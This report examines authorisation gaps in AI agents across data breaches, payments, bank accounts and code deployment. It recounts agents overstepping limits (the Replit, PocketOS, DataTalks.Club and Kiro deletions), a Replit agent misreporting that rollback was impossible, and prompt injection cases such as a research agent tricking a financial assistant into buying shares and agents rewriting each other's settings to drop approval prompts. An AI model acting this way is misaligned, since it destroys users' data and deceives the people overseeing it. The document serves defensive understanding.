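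Nobody can undo a disclosure, so the law focuses on warning people in time to protect themselves. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, requires the organisation responsible for the data to notify the authorities within 72 hours of learning of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people concerned. A supplier that processes data for the organisation must tell it about a breach without undue delay. In a case like Drift, the supplier therefore has to notify hundreds of companies, and each of them has to notify its own customers.

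The notice to the authorities should also describe the kinds of records involved and roughly how many people they concern. A company that logs only its agents' final answers may be unable to provide these details, because it doesn't know what else the agents sent or where they sent it.

Companies also face legal risks besides late or missing notices. Okta argues that an agent can breach the GDPR's security requirements by showing personal data to unauthorised colleagues, even if nothing leaves the company, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue. It also cites a Californian law that lets consumers claim $100 to $750 each per incident, and thinks the law could cover internal leaks through agents. For one incident affecting 10,000 customers, claims would total between $1 million and $7.5 million.

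These duties fit the Medicare case poorly. Australia's notification scheme covers breaches of personal information that are likely to cause serious harm, so if OpenAI is right that the agent saw no such information, the scheme probably required no notice. Breach laws also mainly address the organisation that holds the data. At the Medicare portal, that organisation didn't know about the intrusion, but the company whose agent had broken in did.

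## Agents that move money

A company's chances of getting a wrong payment back depend mainly on the payment method and on whether the law treats the account holder as having authorised the payment.

### From instruction to settlement

In an invented example, the retailer owes a supplier $4,200 for coffee machines, and the purchasing manager tells an orchestrator to pay the latest invoice.

1. The manager sets the purpose of the payment, which is to pay for one delivery. She gives neither an amount nor an account number.
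2. An invoice agent opens the PDF and copies out the amount and the supplier's account number. Whoever wrote the PDF has therefore chosen the payee and the amount.
3. The payment agent fills in a payment order and presents the retailer's credential to the bank.
4. The bank checks the credential, the balance and any limit on the account, and sends the money.
5. The supplier's bank credits the supplier's account, which settles the payment.

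The bank sees the payee and the amount but has no information about the delivery. If a thief sends a copy of the invoice with his own account number on it, the payment passes the bank's checks. This fraud is older than agents, but a clerk who pays the same supplier every month may notice a new account number. An invoice agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier payments has nothing to compare the number with unless someone gives it the supplier's record.

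The $180 refund is safer in this respect because the payment provider returns the money to the card used for the original payment. A muddled message can change the amount, but it can't send the money to a stranger's card unless it also contains the wrong order's reference number.

### Getting a wrong payment back

A payment is final once the sender can no longer cancel or reverse it without the recipient's help. Card payments are "pull" payments, in which the merchant collects the money from the buyer's account, while bank transfers and cryptocurrency are "push" payments, in which the payer sends it.

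| Method | What the agent presents | When the payment becomes final | How the payer can get the money back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Card details, or a token that stands for them | When the time for disputes runs out, often after several months | The card issuer can take the money back from the merchant (a chargeback) |
| Instant bank transfer | The account holder's login, or a key that the bank issued | Usually within seconds | The bank can ask the recipient's bank to return it, if the money is still there |
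| Cryptocurrency | A signature from the private key that controls the wallet | When the network confirms it, usually within seconds or minutes | The recipient has to send it back |

Scammers exploited the speed and irreversibility of Zelle, an American service for instant transfers, and banks, regulators and customers then spent years arguing about who was responsible, according to the trade publication Digital Transactions. Cryptocurrency offers even less recourse. The issuer of a digital currency may be able to freeze an address, but a buyer who regrets a purchase has nobody to file a dispute with. The company in the earlier estimate recovered half of its wrong payments, but if it paid in cryptocurrency and recovered nothing, its expected loss would double.

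Chargebacks protect the buyer, so if the payment agent refunds $1,800 instead of $180, the retailer cannot dispute the error through a card issuer. It may be able to cancel the refund before it settles, but afterwards it has to ask the customer to return the excess.

A buyer may struggle to win a dispute over an agent's mistake. Buyers usually complain that someone stole their card or that the goods never came. When an agent orders the wrong thing, the merchant has delivered what the agent ordered, so the dispute depends on what the buyer allowed the agent to do.

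### What the Agent Payments Protocol records

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide evidence for such arguments. In *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google says it gave the protocol away to keep it independent of any one platform. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard contribute agentic commerce standards to FIDO Alliance*, a working group at the alliance, an industry association that writes open standards for signing in, will develop AP2 further, together with Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework.

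AP2 relies on two signed records, which it calls mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the means of payment, and goes to the companies that handle the money. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a purchase with the user present roughly as follows:

1. The shopping agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and the price.
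2. The shopping agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary code controls and no language model can alter.
3. The trusted surface shows the user the purchase, confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint, and signs both mandates with her key.
4. The shopping agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, such as the digital wallet that holds her card. The provider checks the mandate and issues a payment token.
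5. The shopping agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, who compares the mandate with the current cart and starts the payment.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout. The merchant and the processor then each return a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain a hash, a short code computed from the merchant's checkout that changes if anyone alters the checkout. An attacker who steals a signed Payment Mandate therefore can't use it to pay for another cart. In a dispute, the merchant can produce the Checkout Mandate, and the credential provider, card network and processor can produce the Payment Mandate. Together, the mandates show what the user approved and what each company received.

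The user can also approve limits in advance and leave. In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, she allows a shopping agent to buy a particular pair of sneakers from one merchant within an hour, for up to $200. The agent finds the sneakers for $199 and signs the final mandates with its own key, which is listed in the limits she signed. The merchant and the credential provider then check the purchase against those limits.

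AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. Text planted on a web page might still get the shopping agent to buy the sneakers at a bad moment, but not to buy a laptop or pay $300. These limits are much tighter than an OAuth scope that covers all payments. However, the protocol relies partly on the shopping agent not to sign two purchases under the same approval, and payment companies are allowed but not required to reject duplicates.

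AP2 also supplies some of the shared vocabulary that Surapani and colleagues found missing. It has standard fields for the payee, items, amount, total budget and date, but none of them can express "the cheapest flight to Tokyo".

### Why a correct record does not settle the dispute

In an example Google has discussed, a user wants teal shoes, her agent shows her blue ones, and she approves the purchase anyway. Google says she is responsible because she signed a record that shows blue shoes. This seems fair when she has seen the product, since the merchant sent what she approved and had no way to know she wanted teal.

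The case is harder when she has approved only limits. tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026), a blog post, gives a hypothetical example of an agent with a $400 limit for a flight. If the agent tries to spend $450, the protocol blocks the payment. But if it pays $380 for a flight to Denver International when she meant a smaller regional airport, the purchase is within every limit she signed. Her signature proves that she approved the limits, but they didn't specify the airport.

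The shopping agent also writes the mandates that the user signs. AP2's documentation expects the agent to repeat back what it thinks she wants before she leaves it to work, which gives her a chance to catch a misunderstanding. If she approves without checking, she will sign the agent's version of her request, and the signed record will be evidence against her.

Many purchases will happen without AP2. Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives an example in Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026). A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The retailer has an order from her account, the agent's provider has her instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate. The agent may have used an access token she approved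 weeks earlier that allows purchases, while her instruction not to buy never left the agent's provider.

Luitel suggests giving each task its own reference number that appears in every company's records, and having the provider store the user's original words next to the limits it derived from them. An investigator could then see whether the agent broke a correct limit or the provider translated the request wrongly. In the Denver case, the original words might show which airport the user meant, or that she never mentioned one.

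AP2's specification does not cover how to resolve disputes, how long the companies must keep the records or how to retrieve them. It also does not cover how one shopping agent should pass a mandate to another, so developers of a multi-agent system that divides up the shopping have to work out that handoff themselves.

According to Luitel, the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to find or develop ways to verify that a user delegated authority. But the bill would not expressly require records that connect the different companies in a purchase. NIST's draft paper on agent identity excludes, for now, agents from untrusted outside sources, which would include a stranger's shopping agent.

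### A stock trade hidden in a news request

Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks demonstrated how one agent can make another spend money. They built a financial assistant that could look up a user's portfolio and buy shares, and a research assistant that supplied market news but was under an attacker's control. The two communicated through A2A, a protocol for messages between agents.

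1. The user asked the financial assistant for news about the AI market.
2. The financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant.
3. Before answering, the research assistant sent back extra instructions, disguised as requirements for processing the request.
4. The financial assistant followed them and bought 10 shares.
5. The research assistant then delivered the news summary, and the financial assistant showed it to the user.

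The researchers could see the trade because they had a developer's view of every step. A user of an ordinary chat product would probably have seen only the news. In a companion test, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. The trading test assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, and an attacker could learn this from the list.

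In the earlier examples, an orchestrator passes a bad request down to a sub-agent. Here, a sub-agent with no permission to trade got its orchestrator, the financial assistant, to trade for it. Narrowing the sub-agent's token would not have helped, because the trade used the assistant's permission. Preventing the trade would have required narrowing the assistant's permission when the user asked only for news.

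Palo Alto Networks had not seen this attack outside its own tests and gives no success rate, so the result shows that the trade is possible but not how often the attack would work. The company also sells products that defend against such attacks, but it found no flaw in A2A itself and considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents. The retailer's four agents would therefore be less exposed than an assistant that uses outside agents for research.

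The damage would also depend on the trade. The user could sell the 10 shares and lose only the change in price and any fees. If the assistant had been able to make transfers, the same trick could have sent the attacker money that the user couldn't recover.

### Agents in American bank accounts

*Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) reported that six major banks expected shopping agents to bring new fraud, privacy and payment risks. The banks were warning about future risks, not reporting losses.

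A month later, on 22 October, the news site Axios reported that large American banks had detected outside agents at work in customers' accounts. Its reporter Madison Mills told CBS that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password, which breaks the banks' rules. In others, Axios found evidence of actions that customers appeared not to have approved. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* gives the example of an agent that called a bank with a complaint without first asking the account holder. Mills added that the agents were not hacking or draining accounts and were largely following their users' instructions.

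Many headlines called the agents "unauthorised", which confuses the customer's permission with the bank's. A customer who shares her login has allowed the agent to act, but the bank has not. David Sacks, whom CBS describes as the White House AI czar, told Axios in his reply that most of the activity appeared to be customers sharing their logins, which might violate the banks' terms but was in no way a cyberattack. On the evidence so far, he seems to be right about most cases. The call to the bank is different because the customer had not approved it either. It is the only specific example of an authorisation gap in these reports, and it moved no money.

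Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* also reports that there is no confirmation that any customer lost money through the activity Axios and Reuters described. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* makes the same point about the Axios report. Axios relied on unnamed sources for most of its findings, and Morgan Stanley, one of the banks it named, said it had not observed any rogue agents on its platforms.

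The absence of losses is only mildly reassuring, though, because a bank may not recognise a loss that an agent caused. An agent that signs in with a customer's password has all the customer's permissions and leaves no separate record. According to Mother Jones, a senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell an agent a customer authorised from one that has gone rogue. A banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block such transactions, but banks cannot count any they miss.

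Several banks had already acted before the Axios report. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* sets out what four of them did between 13 and 20 October:

| Institution | Policy on outside agents | What a customer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | They may not log in with a customer's credentials | Share read-only data, such as balances, through approved services |
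| Charles Schwab | It blocks unauthorised agents that try to move money, 10 to 20 times a week | Wait for connections, now in development, that will share information without moving money |
| Citigroup | They may not log in or make transactions | Share limited read-only data through approved services |
| Wells Fargo | They may log in, but the customer carries the risk | Use an agent as before |

Schwab's figure is the only count among them, and it is small. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was describing a possibility when he said of rogue agents that there "could be thousands of them", according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*. Bank of America is also restricting agents. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that the bank is working with AI providers to make sure a person authorises any money that leaves an account.

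Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. National Law Review cites Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who warned that agents could automatically move savings from accounts that pay about 0.1% to ones that pay 3.3% to 5%. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year. A rule that lets agents read balances but not move money protects customers from mistaken transfers, but it also helps banks keep deposits that customers would be better off moving.

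### Wallet and trading agents

An agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet can make payments without going through a bank. If it holds the private key, it can sign a transfer, and the network will carry it out without checking who requested it. A small authorisation gap is therefore most likely to cause a permanent loss in wallet agents. Stein's count of payment tools found a trend towards cryptocurrency, which suggests that developers are building more of these agents.

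Actual losses from agents are hard to establish. Anyone can confirm on a blockchain that money left a wallet, but the transfer looks the same whether an agent misread a request, a thief copied the key or the owner sent the money. A social media post that blames an agent therefore needs support from the agent's log, which usually only the owner or the provider has. Even then, the loss may be due more to a stolen key than to the agent's decisions.

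There is better evidence on whether agents can be fooled. Callsign's *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it* describes a July report by the security company Zscaler on live campaigns that hide instructions for agents in ordinary web pages. In Zscaler's controlled tests, attackers manipulated four of 26 models into making payments. Because those payments were made only in tests, this does not document an actual victim. Callsign sells fraud detection to banks and has an interest in the threat, but it could have chosen a more alarming result than one in which 22 of 26 models did not pay.

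The financial industry's risk catalogue also mostly describes what could happen. FINOS's *Agent Action Authorization Bypass* includes two hypothetical scenarios. In one, an agent that should only answer customers' questions gains access to payment functions and starts making transfers, either because it misread a request or because someone planted an instruction. In the other, an investment agent makes trades riskier than the customer agreed to.

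### Who bears the loss

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act generally makes a bank refund a consumer for an unauthorised transfer, minus a limited amount that grows if she reports it late. But the Act excludes transfers by someone she gave the means of access, unless she has already told the bank that this person is no longer authorised. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* concludes that a customer who gives an agent her login is highly unlikely to get her money back if it makes a mistake.

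That is probably right for an ordinary mistake, but less clear for an attack. If planted text makes the agent pay a thief, the customer gave access to the agent, not to the thief. The Act dates from 1978, and it is uncertain whether software, or the company that runs it, counts as the person who received the login. National Law Review reports that regulators have indicated the law may need clarifying on this point.

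Banks are trying to settle the question by contract. Wells Fargo's terms, effective 24 November 2026, treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer and disclaim any duty to monitor agents. Under Chase's new agreement, effective 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. Consumers cannot waive their rights under the Act, so these terms probably matter most where the Act leaves it unclear whether a transfer was authorised. Courts may have to decide how far the terms reach.

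A customer can limit her exposure by promptly telling the bank when she stops using an agent, because the Act then treats the agent's later transfers differently. National Law Review advises banks to prepare for such notices by recording the agent's name and making sure they can replace the customer's login. Without a new login, the bank would have to distinguish the agent's next sign-in from her own.

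Card purchases leave the customer in a similar position. Kiplinger compares using an agent to lending someone your credit card, since the bank will treat whatever they buy as authorised. It names American Express as the only card provider that covers incorrect purchases by agents. Among other conditions, the card member must have authorised the agent, and the agent must be registered and pass on proof of what the buyer intended.

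| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief steals a consumer's bank login and makes a transfer | Mostly the bank, if she reports it promptly |
| A consumer gives an agent her bank login and it makes a mistake | The consumer |
| Planted text makes that agent pay a thief | Unsettled, though the new bank terms put it on the consumer |
| An agent buys the wrong thing within limits that the buyer signed | The buyer, unless the merchant takes it back |
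| A registered agent buys the wrong thing on an American Express card | American Express, if the purchase meets its conditions |

Companies that offer agents their own accounts have also left the risk with the user. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes Robinhood's version, which keeps the agent's money in a separate account with a spending limit and a button that shuts the agent off. The article also reports on a panel discussion where the moderator asked who would be at fault if an agent claimed to have bought a plane ticket that didn't exist. A spending limit would not resolve that problem, because the agent might have spent nothing and still left her stranded at the airport.

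Britain gives scam victims more protection. Callsign notes that since October 2024, banks there have had to reimburse customers up to £85,000 when fraudsters trick them into making a transfer. It is unclear whether this covers a customer whose agent was tricked while she was asleep.

None of these consumer rules would help the retailer if its own payment agent paid the wrong supplier, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers personal accounts and the British scheme mainly protects individuals and very small firms. The retailer would have to rely on its contracts with the bank and the agent's vendor.

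The retailer may also lose money through its customers' agents. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that a customer can plausibly claim her agent made a purchase she never authorised, and that payment providers have to reimburse consumers for unauthorised payments. It also expects dishonest customers to use agents to repeatedly buy goods, complain and collect refunds, looking for the fastest route to a payout. A help page where an intake agent reads the complaint and a payment agent issues the refund would be an attractive target.

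## Agents that change and deploy code

The retailer's $200 refund limit is safest in ordinary code at the payment step, because a message from another agent cannot change it there. But an agent that writes the retailer's software can change that code, and if it removes the limit by mistake, the change affects every later refund. Software companies have long put changes through a series of checks before running them for customers. Agents can now do some of this checking as well as write the changes.

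### From a change to a live service

Suppose the retailer wants its help page to show customers when their refund will arrive. The change goes through what programmers call a deployment pipeline:

1. A developer edits a copy of the code, which the retailer keeps in a repository, a shared store that also holds every earlier version. She then asks to merge her copy into the main version. Programmers call this a pull request.
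2. A colleague reads the pull request and approves it.
3. A build server runs automatic tests and assembles the code into a package that can run, known as the build.
4. The retailer installs the build in staging, a copy of the live service that customers cannot see.
5. If it works there, the retailer releases it to production, the live service that customers use.
6. If problems appear, the retailer goes back to the previous version, which is a rollback.

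Each step needs a different credential:

| Step | What an agent can do there | Credential it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Edit the code and open the pull request | Write access to the repository |
| Review | Comment on the change, or approve it if the company allows that | An account whose approval counts |
| Tests and build | Repair failing tests | Access to a test database and the store for builds |
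| Staging | Install the change and try it out | A staging login |
| Production | Release the change, add or delete servers | A production login |
| Rollback | Bring back the previous version | A production login, plus a database login to restore data |

The hosting company Railway offers an agent that diagnoses failed deployments and opens pull requests with fixes, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

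An agent that only writes code needs no production login, but its mistakes can still bypass the later steps meant to stop them from reaching customers. The build server runs whatever the agent wrote under the server's own login, so a test can do anything that login allows. The pipeline's instructions are usually a file in the same repository, so an agent can also propose a change that skips a test. And many developers run agents on their own computers, where old production tokens may remain in forgotten files.

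### When one agent approves another's work

The review step relies on separation of duties, the same rule that stops the person who starts a payment from approving it. Code hosting services typically enforce the rule by comparing accounts, so the account that opened a pull request cannot approve it.

Requiring different accounts to write and approve a change worked well when each account belonged to one person. If the retailer's coding agent opens a pull request from its own account and a review agent approves it through an engineer's login, the service records the engineer's approval, although she never read the change. The rule can also fail when she does read it. If she told the coding agent what to write, she is approving her own change, even though it was submitted under the agent's name. To keep writing and approval separate, the retailer would have to count her as the author.

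Giving each agent its own account lets the log show which agent did what, but the reviewing agent may still rely on what the coding agent tells it. Suppose the coding agent removes the refund limit and describes it in the summary as an outdated setting. A reviewer that reads the summary first will probably look for leftover traces of the setting. A reviewer that receives only the code and the original request, which was about arrival dates, has more reason to object. Both agents read the same files, so text that somebody planted in the repository can mislead them both.

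Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which also weakens review. Suppose the coding agent makes a serious mistake in 20 of 1,000 changes and the reviewer normally catches 90% of them. If the two agents' errors are unrelated, 2 faulty changes get through. If they share a blind spot that covers half the mistakes, the reviewer misses all 10 of those and 1 of the other 10, so 11 get through. The comparison of 350 models that Reid and colleagues cite suggests that using a different model for review reduces this problem but does not remove it.

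In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) applied a strict version of the rule when they used agents to rebuild reported incidents as tests. No agent checked its own work, and a model from another vendor reviewed each build. Ordinary code checked whether harm had occurred, and a person stepped in when a build still failed after three repairs. In a trial, the reviewers and automatic checks together rejected all 8 faulty builds, but also 11 of 18 sound ones. The trial was small and covered test environments, not commercial software, but a company whose reviewer rejected most sound builds would soon be tempted to loosen the review.

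Review offers no protection at all if an agent can reach production directly, which is what happened in the next three cases.

### Replit: a freeze that existed only as an instruction

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from requests in plain language. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software.

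The agent could still change the live data because the app used a single database for both testing and live use. SaaStr says the team had never expected this. The freeze consisted of instructions to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters, and Replit had no way to enforce it. When some of its database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that wiped the database, deleting 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

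The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data. This was false. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually. According to a description quoted in The Stack, the rollback function covers database changes as well as code. The shared database that allowed the deletion may therefore also have made it easier to undo, since the live data was part of the development environment.

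Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss the software without changing it. According to Replit, the agent now works on the development database and, for most apps, can access live data only through a read-only copy, which would prevent it from deleting that data but not from disclosing it.

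Separating the databases was probably the right fix, because the agents that Wang and colleagues tested wiped live data only where testing shared a database with the live site. Planning mode offers less protection. SaaStr doubts it enforces a freeze, and a user who wants the agent to keep working on something else during a freeze has to leave planning mode.

### DataTalks.Club: the wrong list of things to delete

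Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers courses in data engineering. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website other than DataTalks.Club's to Amazon's cloud. He describes what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata.

Claude Code had permission to run Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, databases and networks. Terraform lists what it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes what is on that list. Grigorev had put the new website into the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude Code had advised him to keep them apart.

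1. Grigorev had changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and began to create everything again. He noticed and stopped it partway.
2. He told Claude Code to find the duplicates and delete only those.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer so that the agent could compare the two sets. Claude Code unpacked the folder, and the old state file, which listed the whole course platform, replaced the current one. Grigorev did not notice.
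4. Claude Code announced that it would switch to the destroy command, which would be cleaner than deleting items individually. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it run.

Terraform deleted the course platform, including its database and the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. Grigorev paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. Amazon's staff found a backup that he could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

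Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop. By Grigorev's account, that mistake only produced the duplicates, and the deletion happened because he brought over the old state file. If the file had stayed on the old computer, the destroy command would probably have removed little besides the duplicates.

Having a person watch throughout didn't help. Grigorev had approved deleting the duplicates, but Terraform took the list of what to delete from a file that had just changed, and the command's name didn't show this. He blames himself for delegating the decision. He now reads every Terraform plan, which lists the intended changes, and runs the commands himself.

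### PocketOS: a token for web addresses

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in staging. When the agent hit a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's software.

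Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it worked for the whole Railway account. The agent used it to send a single deletion request, and the production database was gone nine seconds later.

The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

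Crane wrote his account before Railway restored the data. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, says the company recovered the database and the customer has all its data. Tom's Hardware also reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full. Rahman and colleagues appear to describe the same incident in their account of lost backups. If so, the loss they describe was also temporary.

Crane says every Railway token gives full access. Railway's Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, such as staging, but admits that the steps for creating a token didn't make this option obvious. Either way, the token used in the deletion allowed far more than its purpose required. The limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens also restrict where a token works, not which actions it allows. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented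 this deletion, but it could still have deleted anything in staging.

They agree about the deletion itself. Railway gave people who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to change their minds, but the delay didn't apply to requests that programs sent directly, as the agent did. Railway now applies the delay to both kinds of request and also delays the deletion of backups.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, where tokens expire quickly and the user chooses which projects the agent can reach. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong part of a permitted project, so he overstates the protection when he says the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

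Crane published a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model writes such a text afterwards, in answer to a question, and may give a plausible reason that played no part in the action. The Replit agent's false claim about rollback shows that such statements can be unreliable. The deletion request, which both Crane and Railway published, is better evidence. The confession does show, however, that the agent had received a rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing", and the eleven warnings at Replit support his conclusion.

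### Did an agent take down Amazon's cloud?

The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had at least two outages in December 2025 that involved its own AI tools. According to The Standard's summary, engineers had let the coding agent Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours.

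Amazon published a rebuttal that GeekWire calls unusually pointed, and Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes its main points. Amazon acknowledged one brief disruption in one of its 39 AWS regions, which affected Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend. It blamed misconfigured access controls and called the claim about a second event "entirely false".

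The two sides differ less about the first event than the headlines suggest. In Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, so it accepts that they were involved. It adds that Kiro normally asks before it acts, but that the employee had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon presents this as a reason not to blame the AI, but it is also an authorisation gap, since the employee's login let the agent do something nobody had meant to allow.

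Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same outage. But an employee may hold excessive permissions for years without using them, while an agent working under her login may use them the first time they would help it finish a task. The second outage remains unconfirmed. Unnamed employees say it happened, and Amazon denies it but has an interest in doing so.

The news aggregator Particle News reports that AWS afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access. If so, AWS responded by separating duties, much as a bank would after a wrong payment.

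### Agents that can change each other's settings

Coding agents usually read their settings from files on the developer's computer, often in the project folder. The settings determine which commands an agent may run without asking, which tool servers it connects to and which standing instructions it follows. An agent with permission to edit the project can treat these files like any others.

In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that planted text could get a coding agent to edit its own settings and switch off its requests for approval. Microsoft fixed this weakness in GitHub Copilot that August. Rehberger then showed that the problem could return when a developer uses two agents on the same project, because one agent could rewrite the other's settings. The second agent would start its next session with permissions the developer had never granted, and could loosen the first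 agent's settings in return.

These were demonstrations with no real victims. They matter for multi-agent systems because one agent's authority grew through a file, without the agents needing to exchange a message. A company could inspect every handoff and limit every token's permissions and still miss the change.

Vendors mostly responded by protecting their own products' settings, typically by asking the user before the agent changes them. This helps less when the agents come from different vendors, because each product has to treat the other's files as sensitive too. Keeping all agents' settings in folders that no agent can write to is more reliable, but a developer who runs agents under her own login has to set this up herself.

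### What rollback and backups can restore

A rollback restores an earlier version of the software, and a backup restores data as it was when the backup was made, but neither affects anything that has already left the company's systems.

| What went wrong | What the company can do | What it cannot get back |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code on its own servers | Roll back to the previous version | The effects of the faulty version, such as refunds it paid |
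| Deleted or damaged records | Restore a backup | Data written since the backup |
| A published password or key | Replace it | Anything a thief copied before then |
| Faulty software on users' computers | Offer a corrected version | Files or secrets that users lost before they updated |

How much data is lost in a deletion depends on the age of the backup. Grigorev's platform made a backup every night at 2 am, and the deletion happened at about 11 pm. If Amazon recovered that morning's copy, up to 21 hours of students' work may have been missing. Crane was missing three months of data until Railway recovered the rest.

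Some services keep a continuous history, so a customer can go back to a chosen moment. Replit's *Data recovery* gives 7 days of history for production databases on its Core plan and 28 days on its Pro and Teams plans. If an agent damages records and nobody notices for ten days, a Core customer can no longer go back to a time before the damage.

Restoring an entire database also removes correct data. Suppose a faulty release starts marking the wrong orders "refund due" at noon on Monday, and the retailer notices at noon on Tuesday. Returning the database to Monday noon corrects the orders but deletes a day of sales. It also doesn't reverse refunds the payment provider has already sent. Similarly, when Crane restored the old backup, his newest customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

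Rolling back only the code can also break an app. Replit warns that some database changes are incompatible with an app's existing code, so the old code may not work with the new database. On Replit, rolling back to a checkpoint restores the code, the development database and the agent's memory together, but Replit says it never affects the production database. Restoring the agent's earlier memory may erase its record of the mistake, so the agent may repeat it.

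Grigorev and Crane both recovered their data because their hosting companies held copies that the customers could not see and could not have counted on. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it to check that the backup works.

If an agent commits a password to the repository, deleting it from the current version doesn't remove it from the earlier versions the repository keeps. The company has to replace the password and find out what anyone who copied it could have accessed. At PocketOS, that would have been an entire Railway account.

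A company has even less control over software that users have installed. It can publish a fix, but it may not know who has the faulty version, and some users never update. Mistakes are therefore harder to correct when an agent has permission to publish software than when it can only release software on the company's own servers, even though both may appear in the pipeline as the same final step.

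## What the incident records show

Most public knowledge about harm from agents comes from catalogues of news stories, company statements and security researchers' findings. The catalogued cases fall into roughly seven categories, and the table gives one example of each. The stolen-credential example is a first-hand account by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, of a theft from its own systems.

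| Category | Case | Realised or demonstrated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive change without an attacker | A user told an OpenClaw assistant only to suggest deletions. It lost that instruction when it shortened its working context, and deleted more than 200 emails | Realised | The limit existed only in the agent's context |
| Wrong or unwanted payment | A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 | Realised | The agent could charge his card without asking him |
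| Data shown to the wrong party | Microsoft's Copilot returned private code and working secrets after the owners had closed their repositories to the public | Realised | The owners' change did not reach Copilot's stored copy |
| Action prompted by injected text | An email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out confidential data | Demonstrated | Copilot could follow instructions from a stranger who had no right to the data |
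| Misuse of a stolen agent credential | An attacker took an access key through a dashboard that a METR researcher used to run agents | Realised | A fault switched off the dashboard's login check and left it open to anyone |
| Use of a valid login beyond the task | Coding agents put internal screenshots into public repositories under employees' accounts | Realised | The accounts allowed publishing, and nothing asked the employees first |
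| Error or instruction spread between agents | A trader sent the chatbot Grok a request in Morse code, Grok relayed it, and another agent moved cryptocurrency out of a wallet | Realised | The second agent acted without checking who was behind the request |

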